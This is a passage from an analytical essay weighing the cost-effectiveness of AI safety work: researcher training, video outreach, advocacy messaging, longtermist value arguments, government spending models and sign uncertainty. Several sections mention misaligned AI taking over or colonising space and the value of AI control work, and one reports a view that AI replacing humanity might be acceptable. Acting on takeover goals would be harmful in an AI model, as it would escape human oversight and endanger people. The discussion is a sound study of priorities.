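The CAIS models are guesses about what programmes would do, made before the recent growth in training. Evaluations since then have mostly covered what participants did afterwards. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations in the field. But MATS is very selective, and many of those alumni might have entered the field without it.

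Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to isolate that effect for AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme. It counted only people who moved into safety research because of the camp. If none of the people who didn't answer its survey had changed direction, the rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6 per cent. Arb thought 7.9 per cent more reasonable and expected 5 to 10 per cent in future. If a camp spends $2,000 on each participant, an extra researcher costs $25,000 at 8 per cent and $125,000 at 1.6 per cent. Crediting a programme with everyone who later works in the field would give a rate of 80 per cent, and so a cost of only $2,500.

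In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on large-scale risks or seemed likely to. In answer to an open question, 60 per cent listed something that its capacity-building team was funding as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. The most common answers were university groups (25 per cent) and the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20 per cent). These figures are probably too high, because the sample came partly from the organisations under study and respondents knew who was asking.

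They also can't be added up. Neel Nanda, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* quotes his account of what changed his mind, which includes a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer programme, a university group, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. Crediting each of these seven influences with his whole career would count it seven times. He might still have entered the field if any one of them had been missing, but not if all of them had, in which case no division of the credit is obviously right.

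Fellowships could cheaply get better evidence of their effect on careers. Many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so they could choose among borderline candidates by lottery and compare the later careers of the winners and losers.

Trainees may also no longer be what the field needs most. Research fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people in the 2025 count. Organisations have trouble finding senior researchers to supervise these graduates, and are short of experienced managers and people who understand both policy and technology. A programme that turns an engineer with ten years' experience into a research manager could do more good than one that adds several beginners, because the manager lets an organisation hire beginners who are already trained.

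### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Informing the public is harder to evaluate than training, since viewers rarely report what they did next. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a study with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, made a first attempt using videos. The measure is

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message.

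The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for people with more influence, up to perhaps a billion for an audience of only the US president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important point, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video's message matches what the funder wants said. A funder who most wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause.

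Good channels produce 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. A dollar spent on YouTube advertisements buys about 8 unweighted minutes, and a dollar spent paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

Much of the videos' advantage can come from the weights. Miles's channel had cost an estimated $1 million and been watched for about 31.6 million minutes, or 32 minutes per dollar, four times what a dollar of advertising buys. His audience weight of 12 raises this to about 380. Abramovitch chose such a high weight because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and a few said they worked in AI safety partly because of him.

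The data were also rough. One creator objected that Abramovitch had greatly undercounted the time people spent watching the creator's short videos and overstated their cost, and that the result should have been 389 weighted minutes per dollar, not 18. Abramovitch stood by his cost estimate because it included weeks of unpaid work. He had also assumed that people watch a third of each video, but viewers watched only 12 per cent of the length of the same creator's most popular podcasts.

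Even perfect data of this kind would measure only attention, and a viewer can watch for hours without changing their vote or career. Suppose a dollar buys 32 minutes of viewing, or about three viewings of a ten-minute video. If one viewing in 100,000 leads somebody to become a safety researcher, each new researcher costs about $31,000, which compares well with training programmes. If the rate is one in 10 million, the cost rises to $3.1 million, though the viewer minutes per dollar are the same. Guesses about the value of an hour of watching range from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour of reading about the same subject.

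Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, has used a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to argue for a three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers. The figure is an average over existing channels, and Abramovitch warns that funders should consider what an additional dollar would achieve. Beginners would probably do worse than established creators, at least at first, although one very successful fellow could attract enough viewing to justify funding the whole group.

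### Public opinion, and which messages change it

Most Americans are already uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe, and 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits, and answers to questions about unfamiliar technology can depend heavily on wording. Both surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have increased concern.

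Dickens points out that AI regulation is much more popular with the public than with Congress or the Trump administration. This gap is the best argument for campaigning, because voters can punish elected officials who ignore public opinion. But it also suggests that agreement in a poll has little effect while people vote on other issues. Persuading someone who already favours regulation to call their representative may do more than persuading a doubter to agree.

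In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, who were shown headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract from those harms. But participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, and a worry expressed just after reading a headline may not last.

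### Blunt messages or moderate ones

MIRI (2024) seeks support for an international halt by telling policymakers bluntly that, without one, AI smarter than people will kill everyone, including the policymakers' children. Well-meaning advisers had urged it instead to preserve its credibility by keeping to opinions that politicians consider respectable.

MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. Many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, and MIRI says some of their staff privately share its view but soften it in public. Audiences are tired of being manipulated and notice when someone speaks frankly. Most importantly, the measures MIRI wants are so drastic that no official would support them without understanding the reason for them. MIRI accepts that it may lose some invitations, and admits it is new to politics and probably making mistakes.

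It also decided to let others organise protests and build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, and it wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. It put books and websites first because they stay useful for years and give people somewhere to learn more after hearing about the subject on the news.

The case for moderation is that small laws are easier to pass and can be strengthened later. MIRI fears that compromise will weaken a good law until it is useless. Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples and had the impression that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not, as it did with the environment, though he also found cases where it did not. SB 1047, a moderate bill on the safety of the most advanced models, nearly became law in 2024, when California's legislature passed it but the governor vetoed it.

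Suppose that a blunt campaign raises the chance of a strong treaty by 1 percentage point, and that the treaty would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 points. The campaign is then worth 500 microdooms. If a diplomatic campaign raises the chance of a modest law by 20 points, and the law would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 points, that campaign is worth 400. These inputs are invented, and a small change in any of them would reverse the order.

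Different groups can do both, and MIRI's first reason concerns the value of adding one more campaigner. Another frank campaigner added a lot when almost nobody was publicly asking for a halt, but probably adds less now that members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Blunt campaigners may also make moderate ones look reasonable, or may make everyone who worries about AI look extreme.

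### Recruits who build AI, and warnings that backfire

People who learn to train and test models on a safety course can use the same skills to make AI more capable. On the earlier figures, this does limited damage. An average capabilities worker adds about half a microdoom in four years, while the next safety researcher averts nearly six, so about 12 average recruits would have to join capabilities work to cancel out one who works on safety. But an exceptional recruit who founds a leading AI company could add more risk than all 12, and people worried about AGI have already founded more than one such company.

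Warnings can have the same effect on governments and investors. Dickens thinks that much past advocacy backfired because talking about how important AI would be encouraged others to build it. He recommends saying that AI is dangerous, not that it is a big deal. But the two messages are hard to separate. An AI that could overpower every army alarms most people, but a government that expects to control it may see it as a weapon it needs.

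Campaigns can also divide people by party. Suppose 60 per cent of voters in each American party support a safety law, and a campaign raises this to 75 per cent among Democrats but lowers it to 45 per cent among Republicans. If the parties are equally large, overall support stays at 60 per cent, but a law that needs votes from both parties becomes harder to pass. Dickens's report therefore recommends messages tested on voters from both parties.

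He has some evidence that backfiring is less common than people fear. When he reviewed studies of protests, he found that peaceful ones increased public support, although violent ones may reduce it. Since protest is among the more provocative kinds of advocacy, he infers that milder kinds are unlikely to do worse. He admits that he has no direct evidence for this and that people he respects disagree. He also argues that no law passes without advocates, so waiting makes sense only for someone who expects later advocacy to backfire less.

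### How soon the benefit comes

Someone who trains researchers gives up research now for research that others will do later, and AGI may arrive before they do it. Suppose that she can spend a year on either research or training, that her recruits are as good at research as she is, and that each year of research before AGI is equally valuable. The table shows how many extra researchers she would have to produce to do as much good as a year of her own research.

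| Recruits | Delay before they start | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 4 years | AGI in 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professionals | 6 months | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Undergraduates who start work after graduating | 3 years | Impossible | 1 | 0.13 |
| Undergraduates who first take a doctorate | 8 years | Impossible | Impossible | 0.33 |

Four years is close to Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI research, and 11 years is close to Ord's median for transformative AI. A trainer who teaches 30 people a year and changes the direction of 5 to 10 per cent of them produces 1.5 to 3 extra researchers a year. Professionals are therefore worth training whichever of the three dates is right. Undergraduates who start work after graduating are worth training if AGI is 4 or 11 years away, but those who take a doctorate first are worth training only if it is 11 years away.

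Persuading the public can work faster than training researchers, which is partly why Dickens favours advocacy. He thinks experts would ideally spend 10 to 20 years agreeing on policies before anyone campaigned for them, but AGI will probably arrive sooner. Elections also impose a delay, because Americans chose a new Congress in November 2026 and will not choose another until November 2028. Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated before then, in which case campaigners will have to persuade the politicians already in office.

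## Whether the benefit is as large as claimed

Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. Many people who work on AGI safety think this figure leaves out most of the benefit, because extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If they are right, V in the formula P × S × M × V is so large that almost any reduction in risk outweighs everything else people could do with their time and money.

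### The argument from future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second war many times worse, though it kills only 1 per cent more of the population, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might continue for billions of years.

Nick Bostrom has estimated how many descendants there could be. Vasco Grilo quotes the calculation in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, mostly as minds running on computers, and gives this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He then considers lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is

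10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's own answer was 10²⁰, an arithmetical error that Grilo corrects. Either number is billions of times the present population. Grilo also calculates that if averting a microdoom costs about $4.6 million, the median of the benchmarks he collected, and the expected future contains 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, each dollar saves 3 × 10³⁹ of them. He thinks this conclusion is wrong.

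### What constant danger does to the future

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction likely have the least reason to accept such numbers. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)ⁱ, and the future is worth

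v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing afterwards. If humanity survives the century, it gains the century itself, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

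f × r × v / r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Removing it completely is worth one century.

A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk per century, r, is higher. Its value is 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v when r is 20 per cent and 0.02v when r is 50 per cent. The value falls because a world that escapes one catastrophe will probably soon suffer another if every century is that dangerous. At 20 per cent a century, humanity has about one chance in 5 billion of lasting 100 centuries.

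Later centuries might be worth more than this one, since they could have more people living better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of the nth century grow in proportion to n, n² or n³. Value might grow cubically if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. The table converts his formulas to a one-point cut.

| Value of the nth century | r = 50% | r = 20% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
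| Constant | 0.02v | 0.05v | 0.5v |
| Grows with n | 0.04v | 0.25v | 25v |
| Grows with n² | 0.12v | 2.25v | 2,475v |
| Grows with n³ | 0.52v | 30v | 370,000v |

Growth raises every figure, but most for optimists. It has to begin soon to make much difference to a pessimist's figure, because a pessimist expects humanity to last only a few centuries. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is realistic, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

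Making every future century safer at once does not help much either. If r is 20 per cent, lowering the risk in every century by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth only five-ninths of a century. Lowering it by nine-tenths, to 2 per cent, is worth 45 centuries, but nobody has proposed anything that would plausibly achieve this.

### The time of perils

The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that risk is high this century and then falls to 0.1 per cent a century for good. Surviving this century is now worth v/0.001, or 1,000v, and a one-point cut is worth

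0.01 × 1,000v = 10v.

That is 200 times the 0.05v above. The present level of risk no longer affects the value of each percentage point, so a pessimist has as much reason to act as an optimist. The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan's term for such a dangerous period, is that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there.

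The benefit is as large as claimed only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In the next table, the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period, and an intervention cuts the first century's risk by one percentage point.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0v | 10v | 100v |
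| 2 centuries | 0.8v | 8v | 80v |
| 5 centuries | 0.4v | 4v | 41v |
| 10 centuries | 0.2v | 1.4v | 13v |
| 20 centuries | 0.06v | 0.2v | 1.5v |

*High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and may as well enjoy the days she has.

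AGI is the most obvious way to end the danger quickly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *time of perils* lists several mechanisms, citing a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman. For example, AI systems with the right aims could stop misaligned ones and police a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement, and then to stay there. *AGI and lock in* argues that AGI would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same agenda for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want other things, but computers can copy an AI system exactly and check the copies for errors.

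*AGI and lock in* claims only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. It also warns that a stable institution with badly chosen aims could be an existential catastrophe. Permanent rule by a dictator might reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, but it would make each later century worth much less than v.

For the benefit to be as large as claimed, aligned AGI would have to reduce other dangers too. Ord puts the total existential risk over a century at one in six, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. Solving alignment alone would leave nearly 7 points, mostly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. To bring the total down to 0.1 per cent, AI would have to cut those remaining risks by a factor of about 70.

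In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false". The later article concludes more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive. His general reason for doubt is that pessimists blame new technology for the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful, so they have to explain why risk should fall instead of rise. He considers three explanations.

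One explanation for how the risk could fall is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's interest in survival. Complete unity would make the problem at most 20 times as important to its government, whereas the risk has to fall by a factor of 200, from 20 to 0.1 per cent.

Another comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption creates danger and workers in a safety sector reduce it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should move more workers into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that rogue AI and engineered viruses come from technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could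 also push one towards it. Governments may also spend much less on safety than the model recommends, because each country would rather let others pay. This dispute affects the argument over a halt, since Jones notes that in Aschenbrenner's work it can be best to grow faster and get through the dangerous period sooner.

The last explanation is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 a century. An AI capable of taking over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars too.

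None of this addresses the argument from AGI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one article. For anyone who expects AGI this century, that leaves out the most important case. Unlike earlier dangerous technologies, a superintelligence might be able to manage the others.

His objection also requires a good deal of confidence. Someone who thinks the hypothesis only 10 per cent likely, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent, should value a one-point cut at

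0.1 × 10v + 0.9 × 0.05v = 1.045v,

about 20 times the figure for constant risk alone. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent a year, which implies an average of 1,000 more years, while another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. If both are equally credible, and Ng's figure is a tenth of Stern's, the expected future is 5,500 years.

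The next table shows what these views imply for a single microdoom, if v is 8 billion lives of 100 years each.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved per microdoom |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8,000 |
| Risk is 50% in every century | 16,000 |
| Risk is 20% in every century | 40,000 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 8 million |
| Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, given a 1% chance | 10⁴⁴ |

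Thorstad's objection removes nearly all of Bostrom's figure. But what remains is still larger than the estimates that ignore future people, so the objection gives no reason to think those estimates are too high.

### Whether the effects last

Grilo objects to a different step. Nearly all the expected value of the future comes from outcomes with astronomical populations. Preventing extinction in the next few decades makes the worst outcomes less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcomes with astronomical populations noticeably more likely. He expects most of the probability to move to outcomes that are only slightly better. In his most extreme example, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

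He also points out that when researchers can measure an intervention's effects, as they can with health programmes, the effects fade within years or decades. People who expect safety work to have permanent effects should therefore give evidence for this. As far as he knows, no one has done more than guess how much lowering the near-term risk of extinction would add to the value of the far future.

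To illustrate, he supposes that an intervention's effect on the probability of an outcome falls exponentially with the outcome's value, so the effect is practically zero for an outcome with 10⁵² lives. The result depends entirely on this choice, because if the effect fell only in proportion to the outcome's value, the largest outcomes would still account for most of the benefit. There is also no reason why outcomes of similar value should be the ones that easily replace each other. For example, a child who survives malaria at five is much more likely to live to 60 than to die at six.

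The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on the danger that the survivors face next. Suppose an intervention prevents a catastrophe, but the same catastrophe threatens again with a 10 per cent chance each year. The world then lasts another ten years on average, and cutting the initial risk by one percentage point is worth only 0.001v. Stopping one reckless company may have a similarly short-lived benefit if another is a year behind. The benefit of an alignment method that every later developer adopts would last much longer. Grilo's argument is therefore a good reason to ask how an intervention's benefits will persist, but it doesn't show that they can't.

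He has another reason to think extinction would be less bad than Bostrom does. If advanced AI replaced humanity, he thinks the AI systems, or some combination of them and humans, would very likely be suitable successors. Someone who agrees could think that human extinction would kill 8 billion people but not end a valuable future.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a million people in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can promise to save enough people that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks a large enough payoff, however improbable, above a certain and moderate good. Maximising expected value is fanatical in this sense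 unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

Bostrom's calculation is open to the same objection. It implies that lowering existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is better than saving all 8 billion people now alive from certain death, if their deaths would not affect the rest of humanity's future.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but this can go wrong when people act together. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in 100,000, and 10,000 people could each lower the risk of catastrophe by five in a million. None of them would act, although together they could lower the risk by 5 percentage points. Another response is to put an upper limit on value, but then saving a billion more people would count for almost nothing if the world already contained enough people.

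On the logarithmic model's figures, joining a field of 3,000 safety researchers is not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet. A newcomer averts about 6 microdooms, and this probability is small because she is one of many people working on a large problem. Together the 3,000 researchers remove 13.9 percentage points of risk, whereas the stranger would almost certainly be lying even if everybody in the world gave him a wallet. The case for her work also doesn't depend on an enormous benefit, because 6 microdooms amount to 48,000 expected lives among people now alive.

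That defence relies on the field as a whole having a reasonable chance of success. Even the pessimist's estimate, a 0.3 per cent chance that alignment research would prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe, is far higher than the stranger's odds. An estimate of one in a trillion would be much closer to them.

The objection becomes serious again if the researcher counts Bostrom's future people. She would then have to abandon her work for any strange scheme that seemed to reduce risk slightly more, however poor the evidence, and let everyone alive suffer to reduce the risk by a trillionth. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a related complaint about policy. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would require governments to impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk.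 Voters would not accept this, and many of them do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

### Counting only people now alive

In his main calculation of how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, Jones leaves future people out altogether. At the official value of $10 million for an American life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

$10 million × 0.01 = $100,000

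a person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger is spread over 20 years, it could justify spending around 5 per cent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that a full year's GDP would remove. If people spend a share s of GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

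δ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Jones's central case assumes a risk of 1 per cent, values of one half for both φ and ξ, and a period of ten years. He calculates that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. He then runs 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. In a third of them, people should spend nothing, typically because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. When he adds one future generation as large as the present one, the share of simulations that justify spending at least 1 per cent rises to 84 per cent.

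These percentages look too high for the inputs. In the central case, money can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, which is worth $50,000 a person, but 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000. The equation for the best level of spending appears to compare the benefit of ten years' payments with the cost of one. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the central case justifies no spending, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, people should spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure.

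The correction matters less than the assumption about how effective the spending is. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 340 lives in the United States, out of a population of 340 million, which is worth $3.4 billion at $10 million a life. So $1 billion of American spending pays for itself if it averts 0.3 microdooms. In Jones's central case, $1 billion averts only 0.12. But if a safety researcher's career costs $10 million, the same money pays for 100 careers, which would avert nearly 600 microdooms in the logarithmic model of a field of 3,000 people.

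Jones's central case and the logarithmic model therefore differ by a factor of about 5,000, partly because in Jones's formula the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth. A small field probably has some cheap and valuable work left to do. If so, the formula is a poor guide to spending a few billion more, even if it is reasonable for spending trillions. Even if the logarithmic model is 1,000 times too optimistic, the 100 careers would still be worth about $2 billion to Americans alone. But they would be worth nothing if the research didn't work, and would do net harm if it hastened the catastrophe.

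Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should do much more. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war:

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.17.

If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, so an American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI alone accounts for a little under 0.6 percentage points of that chance. Removing that part would be worth nearly $60,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million.

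They call the figures for AI the most speculative, but argue that these need not be accurate, because many precautions are worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds some low value. They also think that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first. They therefore think people who care most about the distant future should support policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which benefits voters, instead of asking voters for sacrifices.

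However, the benefit to a government depends on its country's population. Averting a microdoom saves an expected six people in a country of 6 million, so the value per life that justifies spending $3.4 billion in the United States would justify only $60 million there. If every government counts only its own citizens, each will spend less on safety than would be best for all of them together, unless they agree to share the cost.

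The case for some projects still depends on the value of future people. Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe would save almost nobody now alive, but they might allow civilisation to recover. Shulman and Thornley think that governments should fund them only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay, and that people who want more spent should try to persuade their fellow citizens.

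## Whether the effort should go elsewhere

The case for working on AGI assumes that the work does more good than harm and that AGI deserves the effort more than other problems do. Critics dispute both. Some think safety work may have made AI more dangerous. Others think that AI is an ordinary technology, that its present harms matter more than its future ones, or that people should worry less about extinction and more about what kind of future people will have if they survive.

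### When nobody knows whether the work helps

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an intervention helps or harms on balance. Suppose that a project has a 55 per cent chance of averting 100 microdooms and a 45 per cent chance of adding 100. Its expected benefit is

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 microdooms,

or 80,000 lives among people now alive. If the two chances are the other way round, the project costs 80,000 lives in expectation. Larger stakes don't help, because counting future generations multiplies the possible harm by as much as the possible benefit. A malaria charity seldom has this problem, since when it fails it usually just wastes the money.

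The doubt has some basis in history. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong. They thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought AGI closer, though they were quite uncertain whether the world would be better without these companies. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* suspects instead that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement, because companies had their own reasons to study how models work. If so, the movement deserves little blame or credit for how AI developed. The commenter concludes that the movement's money would have done more good if spent on malaria nets and helping caged hens.

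Researchers could settle parts of this by estimating how many months earlier a company reached some level of ability because of its safety-minded founders, or by counting how often capability teams use published safety methods. The leaders of a new project could write down in advance what they would expect to see if it were backfiring, such as a rival starting a larger training run in response. In the example above, a study that reliably showed whether the project helps or harms would let a funder go ahead only if it helps, raising the expected gain from 10 microdooms to 55. But such studies measure only the early effects, and nobody can observe whether a lost month would have prevented a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

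In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) raises a much more fundamental difficulty. He argues that someone who cares equally about everyone, at every time and place, has no grounds for preferring any action to any other. To prefer one, she would need reason to expect that a far better-informed version of herself would judge its total consequences to be better. But many of the consequences have never occurred to her, and she has only a vague idea of the rest, so any value she assigns them is arbitrary. He thinks people can trust such judgements when they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. Nobody can claim either about the distant future, and people who study it keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

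DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, works through an example about AI control. In his model, misaligned AI colonises space, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. The work on control changes the probability of each future, and its benefit is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the value of that future. In one case the work makes the misaligned future 2 percentage points less likely, and the others 1, 0.1 and 0.9 points more likely. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the benefit is

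−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because AI systems would have been more thoughtful or cooperative, the benefit becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and that this is his point, because nobody has grounds for ruling them out.

The negative result holds only if a future run by misaligned AI would be better than one run by benevolent people. Someone who counts only people now alive would hardly accept that if the AI kills those people, and the estimate that a safety career saves 48,000 expected lives counts only them. Such a person still has to ask whether safety work lowers the risk of a takeover, since it might make companies complacent, but evidence can help answer that question.

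In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for replies to DiGiovanni and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Elliott Thornley won first place for arguing that people can at least reject an action that is best under no reasonable set of beliefs. Jesse Clifton, another judge, replied that this leaves too many options open. For example, he said, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set of beliefs and terrible under another, under which one should leave to campaign for a pause.

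Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, wanted to replace yes-or-no verdicts with degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' possible values by the sum of half their ranges. If a project might be worth anything from −20 to 60 microdooms, and doing nothing is worth zero, the project scores 20 / 40 = 0.5. Clifton doubts that anyone can say where such ranges end. West (2026) is more hopeful. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, which people can estimate and reduce by deliberating longer.

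Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument doesn't favour malaria nets over work on AGI. Saving a child also changes who will be alive centuries from now, in ways nobody can trace. The nets are the better choice only for a donor who sets aside every consequence she can't judge and compares the rest.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use the term to mean that AI is unimportant.

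They expect AI to change the world over decades because an invention is only the first stage. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on one. People first use the editor to make simple programs, and only later change how they live and work to take full advantage of it. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

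If this is right, a halt could do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes everyone's safety depend on restrictions that a single leak can defeat. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit any kind of harm and recover from it. For example, a marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the better defence is a filter on the recipient's side. They also want developers to report incidents, governments to protect whistleblowers, and hospitals and power companies to improve their computer security.

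The events of 2026 fit some of these claims better than others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's mind because of a single release, as some readers did when GPT-5 disappointed them. The same caution applies to the Riemann proof. The long waits of Anthropic's agents and the two rejected papers in Kapoor's study with Kirgis and others are evidence that AI still depends heavily on people.

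The hardest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain is the AI-driven acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but an AI company can use its own model the day it is ready, so the slow spread of AI through the economy does little to slow a feedback loop inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such a loop produces ability, and that turning ability into power still requires factories, customers and permission.

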